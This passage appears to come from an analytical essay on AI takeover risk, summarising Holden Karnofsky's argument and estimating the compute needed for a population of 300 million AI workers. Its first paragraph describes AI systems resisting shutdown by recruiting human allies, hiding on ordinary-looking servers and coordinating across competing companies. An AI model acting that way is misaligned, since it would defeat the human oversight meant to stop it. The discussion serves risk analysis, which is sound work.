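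Karnofsky thinks that trying to switch off the servers would make a takeover harder but probably wouldn't prevent it, because the AI systems might recruit human allies or hide on servers that seemed to be doing ordinary work. He also doubts that having many competing companies would help if their systems coordinated. He sets aside why AI systems would turn against people, so the count supports only the claim that they could succeed if they did.

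His population of 300 million would need 3×10^22 FLOP/s if each member needed 10^14. That is the peak throughput of 30 million H100-equivalents, or one and a half times the world's total at the end of 2025. If 10^14 FLOP/s is right, the world may have enough chips for such a population years before 2036. The population would need 300 million H100-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, and 30 billion at 10^17.

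Renting more chips can increase the number of machine workers quickly only while other users have chips to give up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. Taking over the rest would multiply their computing power by five to seven. If the two companies' computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's total, they would use about 80% of that total within five years. After that, the number of machine workers could grow only as fast as factories made new chips or developers reduced the computation each worker needs.
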